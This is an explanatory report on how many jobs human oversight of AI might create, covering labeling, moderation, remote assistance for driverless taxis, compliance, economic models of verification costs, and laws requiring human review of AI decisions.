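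Moderators must be fluent in a language and know local politics and slang, and they often have only seconds to judge each post in a queue of hundreds or thousands. Some must be right 98 or 99 percent of the time. If they miss the target, they can lose a bonus that makes up half or more of their pay, and in the Philippines a whole team may lose its days off because one member fell short. Moderators' contracts are usually short, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from complaining.

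The material that data labelers review can harm them. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labeled images in Kenya since 2018, told AFP (2025) about spending whole days looking at corpses and crime scenes without mental health support. Kanyugi is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members in Nairobi. According to AFP, Kenya has no law on data annotation work.

An American clerk could learn to moderate English-language posts about as quickly as a Filipino graduate, but wages largely decide where the jobs go, as they do for security guards in poorer countries. Guards have to be on the premises, whereas a platform can send its moderation anywhere with an internet connection. It can now also give more of the work to AI.

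### Decision reviewers and remote assistants

People who review AI decisions rarely have job titles that mention this work. A claims handler who approves payouts proposed by software is still listed on the payroll as a claims handler. Occupational surveys therefore cannot pick out the reviewers, and their number could double without any change in the official figures.

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, suggests that most reviewers are existing staff. Where companies introduced generative AI, professional and technical workers spent more of their time overseeing processes and less carrying them out. The MIT researchers compare them with airline pilots, utility operators and factory technicians, who have supervised automated systems for decades. The quality of such jobs varies widely. Operators in nuclear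 power and aerospace are well paid and tend to find the work interesting, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Reviewing AI-generated text can be as tedious as minding machines.

Some companies outsource this kind of checking. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, assessed an outsourcing company, also called Humans in the Loop, that labels clients' data and monitors their AI systems live. These contracts do create separate jobs, but the customer again decides in which country.

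Remote assistance is easier to recognize as a job of its own. When a driverless taxi meets a blocked road, it can send its camera images to an assistant, who tells it what is in the way or suggests a route around it. Official statistics don't separate these workers from other dispatchers and operators, but an example gives a rough upper limit. A company with 5,000 driverless taxis would have 5,000 assistants if it employed one for every car, which is far more than it would want to pay for. At the Goldman Sachs rate, AI eliminates that many jobs in about nine days. The actual number of assistants depends on how many cars each one can look after.

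### Governance, audit and compliance for AI

In a July 2026 survey, 85 percent of responding firms named AI as a top compliance priority, compared with 37 percent for cybersecurity (Sagalow 2026, *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem*). The survey measures concern, though, and a concerned firm may simply add AI to its existing compliance officer's duties, as many companies did with data protection after 2018.

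TechTarget's *How many jobs will AI create for humans?*, by the consultant Kashyap Kompella, calls governance perhaps the most underestimated source of new AI jobs but gives no number for them. It cites LinkedIn data in which responsible AI, data governance and risk management are among the fastest-growing skills in the United States, but skills that people add to their profiles don't measure vacancies. It also cites LinkedIn's count of 1.3 million new AI-related jobs worldwide over two years, but as evidence for engineering jobs, so the figure can't be used to count overseers.

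The best available upper limit on the number of AI compliance jobs is the official count of all compliance officers in the United States, which was 436,400 in 2025. Most of them deal with older subjects such as banking, health and safety, so only a fraction can work mainly on AI. If AI compliance officers earn as much as the others, their median pay is around $80,000 in a permanent job, which makes this the most attractive kind of oversight work for displaced office workers.

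### Directing and reviewing AI agents

Most people who oversee AI probably do it as part of an existing job. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop*. That is roughly 80 million people. Many of them only ask a chatbot an occasional question, but anyone who checks the answer before using it is doing a little oversight.

Software developers have gone furthest. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, and found four forms of oversight:

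- Before giving an agent a task, they configured what it could do and how it should work.
- They planned the task together with the agent.
- They watched the agent as it worked and stepped in when it went wrong.
- They reviewed the finished code.

The last of these was difficult, since agents can produce code that is hard for people to follow. Some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is quicker but less safe than reading it. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all used agents regularly, so other developers may well check less.

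These are new tasks in existing jobs. All 17 were developers who oversaw agents while making software, and such tasks can spread through a company while it hires fewer people. If ten developers with agents can do what used to take 15, everyone on the team does some oversight, but five openings disappear. Kompella expects cheaper software to increase demand for it, much as the spreadsheet led to more financial analysis, and in that case the company might keep all 15. Either way, the number of developers depends on demand for software, and only indirectly on how much oversight the agents need.

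### Who could move into this work

The table shows how well the people AI is displacing match the requirements of each kind of work. It splits labeling into two categories because their requirements have become so different.

| Work | What it requires | Displaced workers who could do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General labeling | Careful reading and writing, and patience with long instructions | Graduates and many clerks | Employers want fewer generalists |
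| Expert labeling | Professional experience or an advanced degree | Laid-off writers, analysts and lawyers | Projects can end within days |
| Content moderation | A language, local knowledge and tolerance of disturbing material | Graduates and clerks | Many of the jobs are in low-wage countries |
| Reviewing AI decisions | Usually, experience of making such decisions | Experienced staff, often at the same employer | Few separate vacancies |
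| Remote assistance | Quick judgment about traffic or machinery | Probably drivers and some clerks | Few jobs so far |
| Governance and compliance | Usually a degree, sometimes law or auditing | Graduates and former compliance staff | Existing staff take on much of the work |
| Directing AI agents | The ability to do the work oneself | Experienced professionals | Firms hire for the whole job, not the oversight |

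Experienced professionals who have lost office jobs have the best chance of getting AI oversight work, because they can recognize good work, and expert labeling and review both require that. But the jobs are worse than the ones they lost. A lawyer or marketing manager who used to have a salary and a pension now gets projects of unknown length.

Recent graduates are worse placed to get this work than their qualifications suggest. Eighty-four percent of the Outlier annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, but only 6 percent were under 25. Among those who also had other jobs, almost half were in mid-career and nearly a third held senior positions. Thirteen of the 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers had looked for experienced people, so this doesn't prove that beginners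 cannot oversee agents. But people mostly learn to spot a bad contract or bad code by working on ordinary contracts and code, and firms have been cutting back the entry-level jobs in which they did so.

Clerks have some of the skills that annotation requires. Ninety-four percent of the Outlier annotators named attention to detail as an important skill, and 88 percent named the ability to follow complex instructions. Any good payroll clerk has both. But only about 16 percent of the annotators had no bachelor's degree, compared with 58 percent of American workers, and xAI and the Korean government have both scaled back general labeling. These limits would affect women most. According to International Labour Organization figures cited by TechTarget, 9.6 percent of women's jobs in rich countries are in the group most exposed to generative AI, compared with 3.5 percent of men's, largely because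 women do more of the clerical work.

Labeling might still help people into better jobs. Three-quarters of the Outlier annotators hoped to use their new skills in later AI or technology work, and half wanted such a job next. Unlike van Burik and Loef's study of Nijmegen's wardens, the survey did not follow people to see what happened to them. The workers CWA interviewed complained of dead-end jobs.

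## How many people AI oversight would need

Many displaced professionals could do oversight work, but the number who find jobs in it depends on how many checkers employers need. The main reason to expect many jobs is that AI produces work much faster than people can check it. If a person had to approve every contract, diagnosis and program before anyone could use it, employers would need more checkers as AI produced more.

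### The cost of producing work and the cost of checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this idea into a model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. For each task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify, c_H, moves much more slowly:

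c_H = w × t_fb / S

Here w is the checker's pay, t_fb is the time a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's stock of experience. A programmer's typing error can show up within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years. The checker is responsible for the outcome throughout, so checking is expensive when mistakes take a long time to show, even if reading the work takes an hour. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

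A firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than a person's wage, and it pays for verification only when c_H is below a budget B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. This divides tasks into four groups, which Catalini and colleagues call zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work without adequate checking |
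| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do the work, and others can judge it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work, and nobody can easily judge it |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose that AI can do 40 of every 100 tasks more cheaply than people, and that people can afford to check 50, including those 40. The verifiable share is 40 percent, and the gap is −10 points because people can check 10 more tasks than AI can do cheaply. In the model, doubling computing power doubles the number of tasks AI can do cheaply, to 80. People can still check only 50, so the verifiable share rises only to 50 percent. The gap grows to 30 points, and AI does 30 of every 100 tasks without adequate checking.

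In the model, unverified work adds nothing to useful output, so another hour of human checking becomes more valuable as AI produces more. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), Christian Catalini recommends organizing companies like a sandwich, in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and people certify the results.

Valuable work does not necessarily employ many people, however. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the checking budget and the time people spend on verification as given, so their model doesn't forecast how many checkers firms will hire. In the model, a firm uses the AI's work unchecked when checking costs more than B. The firm keeps the savings, while much of the harm from mistakes falls on others. Without large investments in training and better tools, Catalini and colleagues expect "a shrinking, over-leveraged layer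 of humans" to vouch for what machines produce.

Their argument for large demand is therefore mostly that society needs more checking than firms will buy. Firms would buy more if they were liable for the harm, because that would raise B. A firm that expects to lose $10,000 from a bad contract has a reason to pay a lawyer $300 to read it, but it may not bother if the loss falls on its customers.

### Why the supply of human checkers may shrink

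Catalini and colleagues think that automation will also reduce the number of people able to check. They call one cause the "Missing Junior Loop". In the model, experience grows with the share of time people spend on ordinary tasks, T_m, and on deliberate practice, T_sim, and it fades at a rate d. In the long run, experience settles at

S = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose people spend half their time on ordinary tasks and a tenth on practice, and experience fades by a tenth each year. Then their experience settles at S = (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 6. If AI takes over enough tasks to cut ordinary work to a fifth of their time, S falls toward (0.2 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 3. At the same pay, halving experience doubles the cost of checking, so fewer tasks are worth checking. Experience takes about seven years to fall halfway to the new level, so a firm that stops hiring juniors today may not miss them for some time.

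The payroll data showing reduced hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI are consistent with this account. Catalini and colleagues also cite a study of robotic surgery, in which trainees had to pick up skills informally because the robots left them less to do. Neither finding shows a current shortage of experts.

Practice could replace the lost experience. In the example, people would have to practice for 40 percent of their time, instead of 10 percent, to keep S at 6. Catalini suggests that simulations made with AI could reduce this time by compressing years of experience into months. But an apprentice earns a wage while learning, whereas someone would have to pay for simulated training, and a displaced graduate probably could not afford it alone.

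The other cause is the "Codifier's Curse". When a lawyer corrects a clause an AI system drafted, the correction becomes an example the next system can learn from. The lawyer is paid to handle cases the AI gets wrong, and each correction leaves fewer of them. Lawyers might do better if they all refused this work, but each one gains by taking the money before a competitor does. Mercor's contractors, who write out what good work in their profession requires, are in this position.

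Better AI could raise or lower the number of overseers needed. A better contract-drafting system needs less correction per contract, but it also makes contracts cheaper, and firms may produce so many more that the total amount of checking rises.

Catalini and colleagues offer no data on what checking costs, and one of their definitions makes human checking look more permanent than it may be. They count verification as human work only until someone can reduce it to a measurement, and reclassify it as machine work once a computer can run the check. People therefore always remain essential in the model, but the amount of checking left to them could be large or tiny.

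### A model in which people are not essential

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studies an economy in which AI, given enough computing resources, can do every kind of valuable work without human guidance. He therefore assumes away the problem that Catalini and colleagues study.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Energy production, logistics and policing are possible examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Examples include hospitality, design and the work of judges.

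As compute grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work. Suppose auditing were a bottleneck and AI did everything else. The rest of the economy would keep expanding while the amount of auditing stayed the same, so each additional audit would become more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using compute for audits too. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because automating it isn't worth the compute.

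Oversight doesn't offer people a secure and growing income, whether it is essential to economic growth or supplementary. If it is essential, AI eventually does it, perhaps alongside people. If it is supplementary, people may keep the work, but the economy can grow without hiring more of them. In both cases, overseers can earn no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If replicating an hour of an overseer's work takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit could produce 5 cents of output elsewhere, the overseer earns at most $50 an hour.

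Restrepo's model has no unemployment, so it can't show how many people lose their jobs. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

The two models disagree largely because they combine human and machine work differently. Catalini and colleagues multiply human steering and checking by verified machine work in a formula that gives each a constant share of income, so the people who do the checking earn more as machines produce more. In Restrepo's model, the contributions of people and compute add together in the long run, and human work becomes a small part of a very large total. Catalini and colleagues object that compute cannot drive growth if nobody can trust what it produces. This objection holds only while machines cannot do the checking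 reliably.

Restrepo's limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023 and that one human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, eight billion brains had at least 80,000 times the computers' combined capacity.

The transition matters more for someone who needs a job in the next ten years. When compute is plentiful and only a lack of better methods holds back automation, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large wage premium. That premium disappears suddenly when AI learns the last of those tasks. Overseers could be well paid for several years and then see their wages drop.

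### A formula for the number of overseers

Neither model produces a headcount, but simple arithmetic can. The number of full-time human overseers, H, is

H = V·s·t·(1 − a) / T

where

- V is the number of tasks AI does in a year
- s is the share of those tasks that someone or something reviews
- t is the number of hours a person needs for one review
- a is the share of reviews that machines do
- T is the number of hours an overseer works in a year.

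Suppose AI does 10 billion tasks a year, 5 percent are reviewed, each review takes a person six minutes (0.1 hours), and an overseer works 1,800 hours a year. If people do all the reviews, the number of overseers needed is H = 10,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 / 1,800, or about 28,000. If machines do 80 percent of the reviews, H falls to about 5,600. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

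| Tasks a year | Share reviewed | Hours per review | Share of reviews by machine | Human overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5% | 0.1 | 0 | 28,000 |
| 10 billion | 5% | 0.1 | 80% | 5,600 |
| 10 billion | 5% | 1 | 0 | 278,000 |
| 10 billion | 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 556,000 |
| 540 billion | 5% | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| 2.7 trillion | 5% | 0.1 | 80% | 1.5 million |

Without machine review, it would take 540 billion AI tasks a year to employ 1.5 million reviewers, a number equal to the estimated shortfall in American white-collar jobs. That is 54 times the volume in the first example. About 80 million American workers use AI, and they would reach that total if each gave it 27 tasks on every one of 250 working days. Someone who directs several AI agents could easily exceed 27 a day. If machines did 80 percent of the reviews, each of these workers would have to assign 135 tasks a day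 to keep the same number of reviewers employed.

AI work could therefore grow enough to employ 1.5 million overseers, but only if employers kept reviewing the same share of it in the same way. At an assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4, or 20 cents a task when spread over all tasks, including the 95 percent that nobody reviews. Once AI can do a task for a few cents, review is the larger expense, and employers can cut it by reviewing fewer tasks, reading faster or having machines do the reviews. Employing 1.5 million overseers would cost $108 billion a year, which gives employers a strong reason to look for savings.

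### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are one of the few cases where both the number of overseers and the amount of AI work are public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and a car's driving system can reject their advice.

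The 70 posts run day and night, so each must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year. At 1,800 hours per worker, each post needs nearly five people and all 70 need about 340, or about one employee for every nine vehicles.

The company provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride. That is about six times the average of 18 seconds per task in the 28,000-person example. At 1.8 minutes per task, 10 billion tasks would employ about 163,000 people. The comparison is rough, because the 1.8 minutes include time spent waiting for a car to ask for help. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators how often their remote staff intervene, but none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

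The same figures can be used to compare remote assistance staff with the drivers these cars could replace. Waymo's vehicles cover over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving, the work of about 5,800 full-time drivers. Remote assistance employs one person for every 17 of those drivers. If office work followed the same ratio, displacing 1.5 million people would create about 88,000 oversight jobs.

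The jobs look reasonably accessible to drivers. Waymo requires a driver's license, a good driving history, a criminal background check, drug tests, and tests of color vision and spatial recognition. But the jobs can be done from another city or even another country. The typical one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds from American centers and 250 milliseconds from centers abroad. Axios reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven operators that uses remote staff overseas. Others may follow if regulators allow it.

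Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 2,300 remote assistants, and employing 1.5 million assistants would take 13 million cars. The number of assistants per car will probably fall, since a better driving system needs help less often.

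Regulators can require far more operators per vehicle. The website Human Progress says that China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly for safety and partly because millions of taxi drivers might lose their jobs. Under that rule, a fleet like Waymo's would need 1,000 operators on duty and nearly 4,900 on staff, almost as many people as the number of drivers it replaced. China has since loosened the rule.

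### Code at Anthropic

Evidence from software development suggests that oversight ratios can rise very quickly. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line. Claude writes about 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

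If engineers work the same hours as before, they can spend at most 1/45 as much time on each line. Code that took an hour in 2024 now gets at most 80 seconds on average. In the formula's terms, engineers must be reviewing a smaller share of the code, reviewing it faster or leaving more of the reviewing to machines.

The 540 billion tasks that would employ 1.5 million overseers are 54 times the volume in the first example. If output per overseer also rose 45-fold, those tasks would need only about 33,000 people, 1.2 times as many as in the first example, so growth in AI's output would have created hardly any jobs.

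Software is probably an extreme case, because computers can test code automatically. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, because AI may write ten lines where a good programmer would write three. The speed of the change still matters for anyone planning a career in oversight. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis from earlier in the year, put the increase at eight times the 2021–2024 level. The two figures use different baselines, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the ratio rose in 2026.

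Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It is unlikely to want many people reviewing its models' output. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly develop better AI.

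### An apparatus as large as regulatory compliance

The formula starts from the amount of AI work, but we can also estimate how much employers might be willing to spend on oversight from the largest comparable effort they already make, regulatory compliance. Trebbi and Zhang's RegIndex puts the average American firm's compliance spending at 1.34 percent of its wage bill. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives regional employment figures that imply about 156 million nonfarm jobs in the United States. If AI oversight became as large as all existing compliance work and paid average wages, it would employ about 2.1 million people.

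That would more than cover the white-collar shortfall. But it would mean building a system for AI alone as big as the one that now enforces all other rules, including those on banking, medicine, pollution and workplace safety. American compliance work took decades to reach its present size, and its share of wages has risen only slowly since 2002. If the jobs paid 50% more than average, which is likely for work that requires expertise, the same money would employ 1.4 million people.

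If dedicated staff did only about 3 percent of the work, as compliance officers do in compliance, only about 63,000 of the 2.1 million would be people who do oversight as an occupation. The rest would be hours added to existing jobs. Using a much broader measure of compliance work, 3.33 percent of wages, would raise the total to 5.2 million but would not change how employers divide the work.

### New roles per displaced worker

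Gupta and Kumar offer one of the few estimates that connects new AI jobs directly to displaced workers. They list 17 kinds of role that AI agents might create:

- Five involve operating and watching AI systems, such as AI Quality Reviewer and AI Incident Manager.
- Four involve redesigning work around AI or training staff to use it.
- Five add AI to an existing profession, such as Senior AI-Augmented Paralegal.
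- Three deal with governance and ethics.

Only the first and last groups, eight roles in all, are mainly oversight. The augmented paralegal is still a paralegal, who used to spend 70 percent of the day reviewing documents and now spends that time directing an agent that reviews them. The new title absorbs displaced workers only if firms hire more paralegals.

The estimate covers the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 580,000 people work in financial, legal and administrative occupations that Gupta and Kumar consider moderately exposed to AI agents. They assume that 10, 20 or 30 percent of these people lose their jobs within three years of their occupation becoming moderately exposed, and that the economy creates 50 to 80 new jobs for every 100 lost.

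The last column of the table below uses a different ratio, taken from Gupta and Kumar's introduction. They imagine an AI system that does bookkeeping about 80 percent as well as a person, with one human reviewer catching the remaining errors of 50 such systems. If each system replaces one bookkeeper, there is one new reviewing job for every 50 bookkeeping jobs lost.

| Share displaced | Positions lost | New roles at 50–80 per 100 | Reviewers at 1 per 50 |
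|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58,000 | 29,000–46,000 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 116,000 | 58,000–93,000 | 2,300 |
| 30% | 174,000 | 87,000–139,000 | 3,500 |

The reviewer column leaves out designers, trainers and governance staff, so it undercounts the new roles. But the range of 50 to 80 has little evidence behind it. Gupta and Kumar took it from the general historical finding that new tasks have partly made up for automation, and they describe it as a plausible bound, not a published statistic. That finding covers every kind of new work, including new industries and products, so it is not evidence of how many people a firm needs to oversee the machines that replaced its staff.

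The evidence that AI is displacing workers is also weak. Gupta and Kumar tested whether their exposure scores predicted changes in employment between 2023 and 2024, across 296 combinations of occupation and region, and found essentially no relationship (a correlation of −0.04). They argue that it was too early for AI agents to have much effect. In the second quarter of 2025, employment in the most exposed industries was 0.6 percent lower than a year earlier, while in health care it was 3.6 percent higher. But this difference may not be due to AI, since health care has been growing for many reasons and interest rates affect finance more than hospitals.

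Gupta and Kumar count about 1,500 American advertisements for AI reviewers and 1,460 for AI workflow designers on the job site Indeed. These numbers understate the total, because advertisements measure vacancies, not jobs, and titles vary. Even so, the combined national count is a tenth of the number of new roles in one region under the lowest scenario. They also report median salaries above $150,000 for AI governance roles, which suggests that employers are looking for experienced specialists.

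Their method ranks several occupations that resemble oversight among the most exposed to AI. The top 20 in the Bay Area include regulatory affairs specialists, first-line supervisors of sales staff and financial examiners, who check that banks follow the law. The scores are only technical estimates, and judges also rank near the top, although constitutional protections make AI unlikely to replace them. But if AI can do much of an examiner's work, it can probably do much of an AI overseer's too.

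## Laws that require human overseers

Employers have good reason to skip human review when it costs more than the work itself, but a law can require it. Suppose a doctor's review of a claim costs an insurer $50, and a wrong denial costs the insurer $10 on average because few patients appeal. The insurer won't pay for the review, even if each wrong denial costs a patient $1,000. If the law forbids denials without a doctor's review, the insurer has to pay for one, much as listed companies had to pay for compliance work after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

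Laws on AI oversight take three main forms, which differ in how many people they employ:

- A person must be able to intervene. Someone can override or stop the AI system, but one person may be responsible for many systems and rarely act.
- A person must make the decision. AI can recommend an outcome, but nothing happens until a qualified person approves it. The number of jobs depends on how many decisions there are and how long each one takes.
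- A person must be physically present, usually as an operator in a self-driving vehicle. This takes at least one worker for every machine in use.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

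The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It lets them decide how to organize their staff, so a bank can give the task to a loan officer it already employs.

Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, requires a minimum number of overseers. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the main uses.

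None of these duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. Duties for AI built into regulated products will now start on August 2, 2028.

EU officials preparing the law estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, equivalent to about a tenth of a full-time job. At that rate, it would take 15 million high-risk systems to create 1.5 million full-time jobs. The officials expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. Employers rarely hire someone for a tenth of a job, so most of this work would go to existing staff.

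The law may also miss AI agents, the kind of AI that is spreading fastest. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and that its oversight duties fit poorly with systems meant to run largely on their own.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement starts in 2028. Audits create work for outside specialists, but few companies develop AI at this level. If ten developers each needed 20 full-time auditors, the law would create 200 jobs.

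### Insurance denials

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, called prior authorization, and can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required a physician or other suitable professional to review such decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public insurance program for older people. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes the state laws that followed. California's law took effect in January 2025 and lets only a licensed physician or other competent clinician make the final decision on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI later that year. The Texas law bars AI from making medical necessity denials at all.

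Seven more states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Washington's law took effect in June 2026, Iowa's in July and Alabama's in October. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws take effect in January 2027. An Illinois law on insurers that reduce claims to cheaper billing codes takes effect in 2028.

Most of these laws restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. In a survey that insurance regulators published in 2025, 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12 percent were using or exploring it to deny them. An insurer that automates approvals can comply with such a law while employing fewer reviewers.

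The requirement for a clinician is also older than the AI laws. When California legislators were considering SB 1120, state law already allowed only qualified clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1120* (2024). The new law probably protected existing jobs more than it created new ones. Three insurance associations still opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

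A Medicare pilot that uses AI could add to the number of human reviewers. Traditional Medicare, the part not run by private insurers, has mostly not required prior authorization. The pilot, now running in six states, uses AI to review requests for certain procedures and requires a licensed clinician to sign off on every denial (PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). Nobody had to sign such denials before, so this is new work, though only for clinicians.

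### What a required signature is worth

The case of the insurer Cigna suggests that a required signature can involve very little work. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that an algorithm at Cigna flagged treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

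At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The table shows how many doctors the same denials would employ if each took longer, assuming that a full-time doctor spends 300 hours reviewing in two months. The four-minute figure was Cigna's target for a prior authorization decision in early 2022, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group. One Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do a good job in that time.

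| Time per denial | Hours of work | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 67 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 250 |

A law that requires only a doctor's approval could therefore create work for a third of one doctor or for 250 doctors. According to PYMNTS, many state bills require human sign-off without specifying how thorough it must be, and states cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

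Requiring a thorough review might not get 250 doctors hired either. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. But he also said that before the system, it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. For one nerve test, Cigna expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives put the cost of processing an ordinary denial at a few hundred dollars. If Cigna had to review each of these claims properly, it would save money by paying them all, which would benefit patients but create no jobs for reviewers.

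In a fiscal note on Arizona's HB 2175, Moss (2025) could not estimate the bill's overall impact. If the bill applied to the state employee health plan, Moss wrote, costs might rise because contractors would have to process claims by hand, or because the plan would pay claims that its automated systems now deny.

### Operators in self-driving trucks

Requiring a person on board does guarantee a job for each vehicle. In 2023 the California legislature passed AB 316, a bill to require a human driver aboard self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. The requirement would have lasted at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered existing regulation sufficient. In 2024 he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, which would have effectively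 banned autonomous trucks in the state, according to Lockridge (2024) in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

Unions then backed a narrower bill, AB 33, which would require a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. It passed the lower house of the legislature in June 2025, and the Teamsters (2025), the truck drivers' union, called on the state Senate to consider it.

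The Teamsters said they supported the 2023 bill to save drivers' jobs and make highways safer (Transport Topics, *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*). Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation and an advocate for the bill, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune (2023)). The bill would also have required the state's motor vehicle department to report on the effects on employment, but Newsom vetoed it.

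Even if the estimate is right, a rule like this keeps drivers in jobs that would otherwise disappear but does not absorb workers whom AI has displaced, such as clerks. It also removes most of the reason to automate, because a truck with an operator costs as much in wages as a truck with a driver. At an assumed $60,000 each, a quarter of a million operators would cost $15 billion a year. Trucking companies would pay that at first and pass much of it on to customers.

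### How long required jobs last

Rules on American railroads preserved the fireman's job after its original purpose had gone. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but in 1937 the railroads agreed with the unions to keep firemen on many of them. Some states also had "full crew" laws that set a minimum number of workers on a train.

The railroads paid these wages and spent decades trying to eliminate them. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads phase out most firemen on freight trains and in rail yards. A national agreement settled the dispute in 1972, 35 years after the railroads had agreed to keep the firemen.

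State laws could be equally durable. Arkansas passed full crew laws in 1907 and 1913, and the railroads were still fighting them in 1968, when the Supreme Court upheld them in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad*. The justices left it to legislators to decide whether the extra safety was worth the cost.

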